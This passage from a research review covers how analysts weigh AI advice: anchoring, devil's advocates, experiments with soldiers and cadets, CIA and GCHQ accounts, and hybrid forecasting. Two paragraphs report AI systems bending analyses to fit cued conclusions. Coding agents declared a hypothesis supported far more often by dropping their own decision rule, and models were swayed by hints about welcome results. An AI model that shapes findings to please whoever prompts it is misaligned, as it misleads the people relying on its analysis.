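Questions about house prices and nutrition are much simpler than questions about foreign governments. The possible answers are fixed in advance, and the AI in such experiments can calculate how strongly each feature of a house supports each price. A language model that lists evidence on whether Country X will conduct a test makes no comparable calculation. It could list five weak items for a test and one strong item against, and the analyst might count the items instead of weighing them. The machine's selection of evidence can also steer the analyst, who may then feel that the conclusion was their own.

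### AI devil's advocates and second opinions

Some designs keep the recommendation and add a devil's advocate. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this with groups in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. A predictive model gave each group a recommendation, and a language model then generated arguments against either that recommendation or the majority's view. Devil's advocates that challenged the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on it appropriately. They usually did not make the task seem much harder to participants.

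Unlike a human devil's advocate, an AI won't hold back objections to protect its career or keep the peace. But analysts may discount its objections, as they do a human's, because they know it was assigned to object. It will also argue as fluently against a sound recommendation as against a wrong one, and its objections help analysts tell the two apart only if they are stronger when the recommendation is wrong.

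Second opinions raise the same difficulty. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Lu, Wang and Yin always showed some people a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation. These people followed fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones, whether the second opinion came from a person or from another AI. Letting people choose when to ask a peer sometimes reduced overreliance without making them follow fewer right recommendations. Seeing disagreement on every screen apparently makes people distrust the machine in general, whereas people who ask for help have already noticed something doubtful about a particular case.

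An agency that shows several models' answers side by side also has to consider how much evidence their agreement provides. Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. If three leading models all give an estimate of 70 percent, their agreement may therefore provide little more evidence than one model's estimate.

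### Whether models given different prompts disagree

A cheaper way to get several opinions is to run one model several times with different instructions, for example as a skeptic, a hawk and a specialist on Country X. The drafts will look different. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) examined how substantial such differences are. The study gave two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, survey data that 73 teams of human researchers had used to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent analyzed the data from scratch 20 times.

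With neutral instructions, the agents used a wide variety of statistical methods. Codex's methods were as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many models per run as Codex. Most of the agents' estimates, like most of the human teams', could not be distinguished from zero.

The researchers then changed the instructions in two ways. One version gave the agents the outlook of a researcher opposed to immigration. The agents chose different methods but reached much the same estimates and verdicts, whereas among the human teams, researchers' views on immigration were associated with different results. The other version told the agents to look for findings that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent, mostly because it left out the rule it would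 otherwise have used to turn estimates into a verdict.

Neither kind of disagreement would help the missile analyst much. A "hawk" and a "skeptic" may reason differently about the file and both arrive at 70 percent, but this agreement is closer to one opinion repeated than to the independent confirmation it resembles. A model told to argue for a test and another told to argue against may read the evidence identically and still reach opposite conclusions, in which case the analyst learns only how the models were instructed.

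Unintended hints can do the same damage. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) had 14 models analyze the prices of 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. The data were invented, so the researchers knew the true effect of the mergers. Some prompts hinted at which conclusion would be welcome. The models that were most accurate under neutral instructions were often the most swayed by these hints. The newest models may behave differently, but an agency can't assume that buying a more capable one will solve the problem. If a manager's question about Country X begins "Given the minister's concern about an imminent test," every model in the panel receives the same hint.

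An analyst can check whether two machine opinions really differ by comparing the estimates given before each verdict. Both models could estimate how likely the engineers' leave would be if a test is coming and if it is not. If one model gives 20 and 50 percent and the other gives 45 and 50, the difference is something the analyst can investigate, for example by finding out whether launch crews normally rest before a test. If all these figures match and only the conclusions differ, only the prompts are left to investigate. Differences in access matter more than differences in persona, since a model given the intercepts may have information that a model limited to public sources lacks.

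### The missile test in three formats

Suppose the machine's estimate for Country X is 70 percent, and an analyst who would have said 40 percent is about to see it. The three formats below are invented, and no experiment has compared them on such a question, so the predictions are extrapolated from simpler tasks.

The first is a bare verdict:

> Country X is likely (55–80%) to test a ballistic missile within 30 days. Estimate: about 70%.

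Analysts should understand this one correctly, because the range and the number appear next to the word, but they cannot check it. If they give it a weight between 0.25, which is typical in advice experiments, and 0.5, which was found among pathologists, their estimate will move from 40 percent to between 48 and 55 percent. It will move equally far whether the machine is right or wrong, because nothing on the screen distinguishes the two cases.

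The second is an argued recommendation:

> Country X will likely test a ballistic missile within 30 days (about 70%). Fuel trucks have reached the launch site [1], a notice closes part of the sea for five days [2], and the president wants a test before the summit [3]. The launch engineers have two weeks of leave [4], probably to rest before the launch. These developments closely resemble the preparations for earlier tests.

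This format will probably shift analysts' judgments the most. It is longer and includes an explanation and four citations, and each of these features raised trust in at least one experiment, whether or not the answer deserved it. It also dismisses the best evidence against a test in passing, so an analyst may accept its reading of the leave order along with the number. The format is better than the bare verdict for analysts who open the fourth link, because they will find that the order contains nothing about rest. Its effectiveness therefore depends on how many analysts open that link.

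The third gives evidence without a recommendation:

> **A test within 30 days** is supported by fuel trucks at the site, a five-day shipping notice, and a report from one source, who has been wrong before, that the president wants a test. The two weeks' leave granted to launch engineers is evidence against it.
> **A routine drill** would also explain the fuel trucks, but drills seldom involve a shipping notice.
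> **A bluff before the summit** would explain why the trucks and the notice are visible to outsiders while the leave order was private. The source's report, if true, is evidence against it.
> This system does not have access to reports from the past 48 hours.

Here the analyst has no number to anchor on and has to decide how much the leave order matters. The house-price evidence suggests that analysts will make fewer errors when the machine's 70 percent estimate is wrong, and slightly more when it is right, because some won't reach it on their own. They will need more time, and some will count the items on each side, which favor a test by three to one. They are also likely to consider only the three hypotheses on the list. The agency can still show the machine's estimate afterward, as in a judgment-first workflow.

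## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and security professionals

Most of the evidence on timing and format comes from online volunteers, students and doctors, so it may not apply to staff whom an agency hires and trains to be skeptical. Only a few experiments have tested machine advice on people in security jobs or in training for them. Two of these compared such people with the public, and in both the security group moved less toward the advice. Whether that helps depends on how good the advice is.

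Both trusting a machine's wrong output and rejecting its correct output have killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recounts two accidents in 2003 that killed three people in total. The Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed, and operators were in the habit of relying on its automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes an example of the opposite error. In 1988, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

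### Forecasts that professionals discounted

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested whether people treat the same advice differently when they think it comes from an algorithm. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight, and could revise their guess. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the estimate when told it came from an algorithm and 30% when told it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses.

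A later experiment compared 301 online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk with 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. Seventy professionals is a large sample for this field; the strongest test of ACH had 50 analysts. Participants recorded an estimate, saw advice from "an algorithm" or from people, and could then revise their estimate. They judged the same photograph and made three forecasts, for which the advice came from a forecasting tournament.

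The public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave both sources little weight, below the roughly 0.3 that is typical in research on advice. Their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, but about as accurate when it was labeled as coming from humans. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring the algorithm.

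The evidence for that loss is weaker than it sounds. The table shows the advice's own accuracy as a Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.5.

| Forecast question | Advice | What happened | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% | No; it sold 76,230 | 0.08 |
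| Will a North American or EU government impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on December 29 | 1.55 |
| Will the United Kingdom formally begin to leave the EU before July 2017? | 54% | Yes, in March | 0.42 |

The average is 0.68, so a person who copied all three pieces of advice would have done worse than one who answered 50 percent each time. Almost all of the error comes from the question about sanctions, which were imposed two days before the deadline. If they had been imposed in January, the average would have been 0.18. Three questions are too few to establish how much discounting advice reduces accuracy, and the difference between the algorithm and human conditions was only just statistically significant. The photograph is clearer evidence, because the advice was one pound off and almost anyone would have been more accurate by adopting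 it.

These professionals were also not full-time forecasters. They rated how often they made forecasts at work on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), and averaged 3.7, compared with 2.3 for the public. The experiment therefore shows how people with security jobs treat advice, but is weaker evidence about people with a proven record of forecasting.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

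Horowitz and Kahn studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as wing-tip shape, then practiced on five images with immediate feedback. In each of ten further rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer, as in a judgment-first workflow.

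The researchers varied two labels independently. They described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still undergoing them. They also randomized whether the recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI with an index of their knowledge, familiarity and experience. Their statistical model predicts that, after advice from an AI, people with the least background switch answers in 20 percent of rounds, those in the middle in 25 percent and those with the most in 16 percent. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

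Switching alone is a poor measure of automation bias, however, because it includes switches from a wrong answer to a right one. Few people scored near the top of the index, so the 16 percent figure also describes a small group. A better sign that knowledge helps comes from participants who had done poorly during practice. Only about half of the switches made on an AI's advice were corrections among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most.

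Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched when the adviser had "extensive testing" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
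| Switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets paid attention to whether the adviser had been tested, and the public barely did. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. (The two switching rates for each group add up to roughly its overall rate, which was 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public. They therefore seem to be shares of all rounds with advice, and the rate under each label was probably about twice as high. The contrast between the labels remains.)

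The cadets also followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The true gap may be wider, because with only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice misled about 11 percent of the cadets and about 35 percent of the members of the public who could have been misled.

Kahn and colleagues treat the last row of the table as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that the two groups rejected good advice equally often. But the measure counts every failure to switch, apparently including cases where the person had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so the 44 percent figure, taken literally, would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten of its correct recommendations. Most of those cadets had probably already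 identified the aircraft correctly. The figures do not show how often people rejected advice they needed.

### What the cadets' advantage may come from

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and military decision-making makes cadets better judges of machine advice, though they say they cannot prove it. Their statistical results give this explanation little support, because the cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for AI background, trust in AI and practice scores, and none of those three predicted who would follow wrong advice.

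Differences in effort and ability are plausible alternative explanations. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than chance, so many of them may not have understood the task or tried hard at it. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. The cadets also all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the public. The course director invited 529 cadets, and fewer than half completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit.

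The public also took part earlier, in 2022, while the cadets took part in May 2025, by which time far more people had used AI chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue that the surveys are still comparable, partly because recognizing an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is a good argument about people's ability to do the task, but a weaker one about their willingness to believe an AI. Among the public, people who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, whereas among the cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 7.

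The experiment also does not show that the cadets relied on the AI by the right amount. Advice that is right half the time is worthless when there are only two answers, so cadets who mostly ignored it did well. If the AI had been right 90 percent of the time, a cadet with 77 percent accuracy would have done worse by ignoring it than by following it. The professionals in the study by Logg and colleagues showed a similar reluctance to use advice and seem to have been less accurate as a result.

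### Approving strikes and deciding whether to shoot

Higher stakes might make people more careful with machine advice, or more eager to share responsibility with it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, tested this with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets and used it in two experiments. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) drew attention to the study in August.

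*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), by one of the three researchers, describes the results. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, though the paper's abstract reports only that explanations reduced the aversion. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

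This is strong evidence that soldiers don't approve whatever a machine recommends, but weaker evidence that they give machines too little weight. The comparison is between AI and human officers, so participants could have trusted both too much, but the officers more. Approving fewer of the AI's strikes is also a mistake only if those strikes were justified. Likewise, an explanation that increases approval of the AI's strikes helps only if it does so mainly for the justified ones. Earlier experiments with the public found that explanations often increase acceptance of right and wrong answers alike.

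According to the paper, as quoted in a reader's comment under the Schneier post, operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, reportedly approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such quick approvals were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If commanders set that level low, individual operators' skepticism may matter little.

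Australian researchers found a third pattern, in which the machine had no visible influence. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip a stranger approached friendly troops, and the trainee, acting as a remote gunner, decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those from an object-recognition AI. The labels could be correct or incorrect. For example, a camera might be labeled as a weapon.

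Neither kind of label made a detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves, but caution that AI may still influence soldiers in real operations. With 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect. The result fits how people behave when checking is easy, since a trainee who can see a camera does not need a label to identify it. The missile analyst cannot directly observe Country X's intentions.

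### Fifty articles in half an hour

The experiment that most resembles an analyst's work took place at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which trains German officers. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 soldiers 50 news articles about the April 2017 sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. About a third of the articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing and a third were irrelevant. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said a conventional bomb had hit an insurgent store of poison gas.

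The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer questions with sources, then 5 minutes to rate how likely various statements were. Fourteen of them had an AI tool that answered questions with references, summarized articles and highlighted names and places. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced military analysts did the same task with the keyword search and no time limit, and the researchers used their answers as the standard.

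| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 18.2 | 11.5 |
| Points from short factual questions | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Points from factual questions with longer answers | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Points from questions that called for argument | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Average distance from the experts' likelihood ratings, on a five-step scale | 0.85 | 1.04 |

The gain was clear on short factual questions, such as how many people were injured, and less certain on factual questions with longer answers. On questions that called for an argument, the AI group averaged more points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With 29 people, the experiment could not settle whether the tool helped on those questions. Nitzl and colleagues sorted the questions into these types after seeing the results.

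The AI group's likelihood ratings were closer to the experts', but the AI group was no more confident in its ratings than the other group. That is reassuring in one respect, since the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiment made people more confident. The German researchers suggest that soldiers in both groups knew they had not had time to read everything. The experts, who took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes, were more confident.

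### Why anchoring needs wrong answers

The higher scores in the German experiment do not show that the soldiers avoided anchoring. A soldier who checked every AI answer against the articles and one who copied them all would both get full marks whenever the AI was right. Their scores would differ only when it was wrong, so scores from an experiment in which the AI is nearly always right cannot distinguish good judgment from blind copying.

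The likelihood ratings have the same problem, because a soldier who anchored on an accurate summary would also have moved closer to the experts.

The AI search answered two questions wrongly, and these could have tested whether soldiers copied its answers. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without poison gas. The right answer to both was none, but the AI always found some passage that seemed to fit. The AI group still had the higher average on all but one of the 21 items, so it must have done better on at least one of these two. Some soldiers evidently did not copy the AI, but Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many did.

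To measure anchoring, researchers have to plant errors in the machine's recommendations. They could adapt Shaw and Nave's design to a case file, with a machine that gives some right answers and some plausible wrong ones, and a comparison group that works without it. If the machine gives a probability, the researchers could show some analysts 30 percent and others 70 percent for the same file, then measure how far apart the analysts' own estimates are.

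The planted errors should be rare and believable. If the machine is wrong half the time, as in the aircraft task, participants may notice and, with good reason, start ignoring it. An agency also has to tell its analysts afterward which answers were false, so that nobody uses a planted claim in a real assessment.

### Why some groups overuse advice and others underuse it

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define the errors. Kahn and colleagues count following wrong advice as automation bias. The Israeli study inferred aversion from a preference for human sources. An analyst could show both by trusting a colleague more than a machine but still trusting the machine too much.

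People also compare the adviser with themselves. In the nine-country survey, participants who got every practice image wrong switched in over 25 percent of rounds with AI advice, and those who got every practice image right switched in 18 percent. This is sensible as long as people know how good they are. The aircraft task gave participants immediate feedback on their accuracy, which analysts seldom get. An analyst with 20 years' experience of Country X may be very confident without ever having learned how many of their forecasts came true. They could easily reject a more accurate machine, while a new colleague with no view on the question could accept whatever it produces.

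How much people rely on a machine also depends on how easily they can check the evidence themselves. The Australian trainees could see the stranger's hands, so they had little use for a label. The German soldiers could not read 50 articles in half an hour, so they had to rely on some kind of search. The same analyst may therefore ignore a machine's interpretation of a familiar satellite image but accept its summary of 300 reports.

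The effect of stakes is harder to predict. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering," in which people defer to a machine so that they feel less responsible if the decision goes badly. This would increase reliance on the machine when lives are at risk, but the Israeli personnel relied on the AI less, possibly because refusing a strike is usually the cautious choice. An analyst who estimates the chance of a missile test has no similarly cautious option, because a missed warning and a false alarm both do harm. High stakes might then lead analysts to choose whichever estimate is easiest to defend afterward, which could be the machine's if their agency has told them to use it.

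### From ten seconds to several weeks

These experiments lasted between a few minutes and half an hour, whereas a strategic assessment can take weeks and involve several drafts, disagreements between colleagues and new reports partway through. In the easier rounds of the aircraft task, participants could see the right answer. The forecasts in the study by Logg and colleagues were closer to an analyst's subject matter, but participants had no case file to study and no colleagues to argue with.

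Some of the differences should weaken anchoring. An analyst with three weeks can open the original reports and ask a specialist whether launch crews normally take leave before a test. Reviewers may notice that a draft relies on a single source. The seven German experts show that a careful answer takes a long time, even with only 50 articles.

Other differences could make anchoring stronger. In the aircraft task, the screen reminded people of their first answer just before they could change it. After three weeks, an analyst may barely remember their first estimate of 40 percent. The machine may also have shaped the work from the start, by selecting which reports came first and which explanations the team discussed. An analyst who then deletes the 70 percent figure would still be working from a file the machine helped to assemble. No study in this group followed people long enough to show which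 set of effects is larger.

Volume may matter as much as duration. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that identifies 100 targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. Participants in his experiments judged only a handful of strikes, and they may be less cautious with 50 a day. Similarly, an analyst who reviews one machine draft carefully on Monday may be less careful with 30 waiting on Friday. The results from cadets and soldiers apply best to short, repeated decisions, such as checking an image label or approving a routine summary. They are much weaker evidence about a judgment like the one on Country X, which a team argues over for weeks.

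## Accounts from agencies and from joint human-machine forecasting

Intelligence agencies and forecasting tournaments both offer evidence about judgments that take weeks or months. Agencies have begun to describe how they use AI, but they publish almost no results. Tournaments score every prediction against what happened, but they use public questions, and most participants have not been analysts.

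### What the CIA has disclosed

On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One also reports that he plans to build AI "coworkers" into the agency's analytic platforms. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

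Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further than Defense One by describing the first report as written with no human involvement. An analyst who reviewed the text could have anchored on it, and if nobody reviewed it, that risk fell on the report's readers. Neither outlet says what the report was about, or whether it summarized raw material or made a judgment that could turn out wrong.

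Ellis said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts," which is hard to reconcile with having it draft an assessment's main conclusions. An analyst who starts from a drafted conclusion is in a machine-first workflow, and neither outlet mentions analysts recording their own estimate beforehand. Checking the draft against tradecraft standards would not replace that step, because a draft can meet every standard and still anchor the analyst's judgment.

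Analysts experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI output have faced practical questions, such as how much confidence to attach to a machine's findings and how to distinguish its synthesis from the analyst's judgment, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The article also describes tools already in use. The CIA's OSIRIS platform summarizes open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. A National Security Agency program translates intercepts from more than 90 languages and helps analysts focus on the relevant fraction of them. That filtering could leave out an item such as the engineers' leave order.

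The same article points out that an analyst may receive a machine's findings in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies' comments, source checks and approval. In that case, the minute it takes to record an independent estimate would rarely delay the finished product.

In June, the CIA's director said the agency will "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go," and that only people can decide which path to follow (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). He said the agency had made nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months. He gave no figures on how accurate its AI tools are, and mistaken forecasts can be counted only after the outcomes are known.

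No public record compares AI-assisted intelligence assessments with outcomes. The CIA may have such results, but outsiders cannot observe classified use, and the officials who describe the tools are also responsible for adopting them. To score its own work, an agency would need to record the analyst's first estimate, the machine's estimate and the analyst's final estimate for each question. In the example of Country X's missile test, these are 40, 70 and 60 percent. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.72, 0.18 and 0.32 if the test happens, and 0.32, 0.98 and 0.72 if it does not. One case proves nothing, but average scores over a few hundred questions would show whether revising made analysts more accurate and whether they should have moved further toward the machine's estimate.

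### What British officials wanted to be told

The most detailed public research on an allied country, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), concerns the people who read assessments. It examined how British analysts should tell senior decision-makers about AI's contribution. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the government. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional threat to an election, using invented output from a plausible AI system.

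The officials scrutinized the AI's findings much more than they usually scrutinize other intelligence. They wanted assurance that the system worked, an expert on hand to answer questions, and corroboration from sources they could interpret. A minority asked how the model had been trained, tested and used before. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, and others had trouble following it. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

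Officials trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes. This suggests they would accept a machine's count of fuel trucks more readily than its explanation of why the trucks were there. They saw its findings as a reason to investigate, but wanted corroboration before taking high-stakes action. That is sensible, provided the corroboration comes from a source the machine has not already used.

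Hughes and colleagues recommend giving this information in layers. Everyone would get an assessment that a nontechnical reader could understand, and those who wanted more could ask for details of the system's performance and limits. Officials could also attend a short expert briefing before a high-stakes meeting. Interviewees generally thought most finished products need only state that AI was used, since the analyst is responsible for accounting for its errors. Too much detail about a tool might lead readers to give it more weight and neglect other sources.

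A more doubtful proposal reduces the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combines them into one rating of "statistical confidence." That rating would help determine both the likelihood term and the statement of analytic confidence, which British and American standards keep separate. It could also hide which tasks a model performs reliably, since a system might count vehicles very accurately but have no record of predicting what a government will do with them.

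The exercise recorded how officials reacted but not whether they decided well, and the officials knew that researchers were watching. No second group received the same findings from a human source, so the extra scrutiny was judged against usual practice rather than measured. That scrutiny is consistent with the Israeli experiments, in which military personnel preferred information from human officers. Attitudes may also have changed since January 2024. The researchers expected them to change as officials became more familiar with AI.

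Hughes and colleagues list anchoring as a risk. In their example, an early AI-based report of an imminent attack keeps influencing decision-makers after human analysts have judged the danger to be lower. The example is hypothetical, but the problem could become more common. The Cipher Brief describes a scenario in which an ambassador questions an AI system in the half hour before a meeting. The ambassador could see the machine's 70 percent estimate before any analyst's, and requiring analysts to form their own judgments first would not prevent this.

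Much less is public about how far allied agencies have adopted these tools. Semafor reports that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI in 2024, but Hughes and colleagues excluded the maturity of British use from their unclassified study. For Australia, *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American policy institute SCSP and the Australian policy institute ASPI, considers uses of AI across an analyst's workflow and recommends actions.

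### Practitioners' concerns about skill and speed

In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) at RAND studied how the US Air Force could use AI to combine different kinds of intelligence, especially to find and track targets. They argue that analysts who understand the limits of a system's training data can anticipate its errors. They also recommend choosing tools that fit existing workflows, because staff are tired of learning new tools. Analysts would therefore be more likely to adopt a judgment-first workflow if the box for entering their estimate appeared in software they already use.

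Warren and colleagues also warn that analysts' skills may atrophy, and suggest building datasets for practice. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, predicts that officers will do less manual collection and processing and more supervision of AI, including verifying its output. That shift could weaken their skills, because people learn to recognize a bad reading of an intercept partly by reading intercepts. It would also turn more analysts into reviewers, who were underconfident in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

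Edmondson, a naval intelligence analyst, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read, which gradually makes deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. He adds that these pressures rarely cause immediate errors. If he is right, an agency that only counts wrong forecasts will notice the problem late. It could also track how often analysts leave a question open or ask for more collection, and whether this falls after it introduces a new tool.

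These arguments come from people who know the work. They identify what an agency should measure, but they do not establish how often skills decline or how much AI contributes to the decline.

### When people and machines forecast together

Hughes and colleagues state that statistical tools reliably improve human decisions, but much of the research they cite compares statistical predictions with clinicians' judgments. That comparison doesn't show whether clinicians improve when they see the predictions. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, tested the combination of human judgment and machine predictions on world events in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition.

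*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that ran from April to November 2019, with 1,085 people and 398 questions on topics such as conflict, disease and oil prices. About half of the participants used SAGE, a platform that combined human and machine forecasts. The rest used a separate platform with no machine forecasts. The machine forecasts came from statistical models, most of which extended past trends, rather than from a language model.

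The best SAGE method had a Brier score of 0.307, compared with 0.340 for the best human-only method, an improvement of about 10 percent. Pooling the people from both platforms and using a better formula to combine their forecasts produced 97 percent of that improvement, without adding machine forecasts at the final stage. Some of those people had seen machine forecasts, however, so the machine may also have helped by influencing their judgments.

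The results for individuals were mixed. The researchers randomly assigned SAGE users to three versions of the platform. The scores below are adjusted for question difficulty, and lower is better.

| What people could see | Average score | Score dividing the best quarter from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| No charts or machine forecasts (separate platform) | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| Historical charts | 0.051 | −0.472 |
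| Charts and a machine forecast | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| Charts and machine forecasts they could adjust | 0.002 | −0.508 |

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that machine forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. The table is weak evidence for this, because scores varied more among people who saw the fixed machine forecast. If the forecast had made some people better and others worse at random, the best quarter would still have looked better.

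Pooling the forecasts gave a more favorable result. On questions for which the strongest model was available, the combined forecast of people who could see machine forecasts was 6 percent more accurate than that of people who could not. Adding the machine's forecast to the pool improved accuracy by another 2 to 3 percent. Neither gain was statistically significant by itself. The machine helped more when few people had answered a question, which is usual in an agency with many questions and few specialists.

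A half-hour of training may have helped more than the machine did. It covered probability, how the models worked, and how to avoid trusting them too much or too little. Trained forecasters later performed about half a standard deviation better than those who had read popular articles about forecasting. The trial did not separate the effect of the lessons on probability from that of the lessons on using the models.

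### How far the machine moved people

*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier trial on the same platform. The researchers compared volunteers who saw a chart of past data with others who saw the same chart and a machine forecast. The volunteers did not record a first estimate, so the researchers used the chart-only group to infer what the others would have thought without the machine.

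On average, people gave their own view a weight of 0.86 and the machine's 0.14, less than the 0.2 to 0.3 that advice typically receives in experiments. This average may not describe any individual, and it cannot show how much of the low weight came from distrust of the machine and how much from people's confidence in their own view.

The researchers measured skill on 126 other questions, which avoids the problem in the later trial. Skilled forecasters gave the machine more weight than others did, and they increased that weight more clearly on questions where the machine was outperforming people. Less skilled forecasters were more inclined to trust the machine when it supported their existing beliefs.

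Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias had a stronger effect than anchoring, but they tested anchoring only indirectly, by examining whether the machine had less influence on questions where people disagreed more. They acknowledge that confirmation bias may have hidden any anchoring. One of their examples looks like anchoring. Forecasters were asked what the South Korean won would be worth on a certain day in June 2018. People with and without a machine forecast gave similar answers at first. Later, those without one moved toward the right answer, while those with one stayed closer to the machine's forecast. The researchers chose this question as an illustration, so it does not show how common the pattern was.

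Seeing the machine's output also made people's forecasts more alike, reducing their variance by about 29 percent. Each person's forecast moved only a little, but an agency that wants the benefit of several independent opinions would still lose some of it.

Abeliuk and colleagues simulated how these habits affect accuracy. Trusting the machine more on every question reduced accuracy where its forecasts were poor by more than it improved accuracy where they were strong. The researchers therefore endorsed people's high trust in their own views, unless there was good reason to expect the machine to do better.

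### The cost of ignoring a machine in 2026

That reason is now much stronger. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly runs contests in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each contest, with zero meaning a tie.

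| Contest | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

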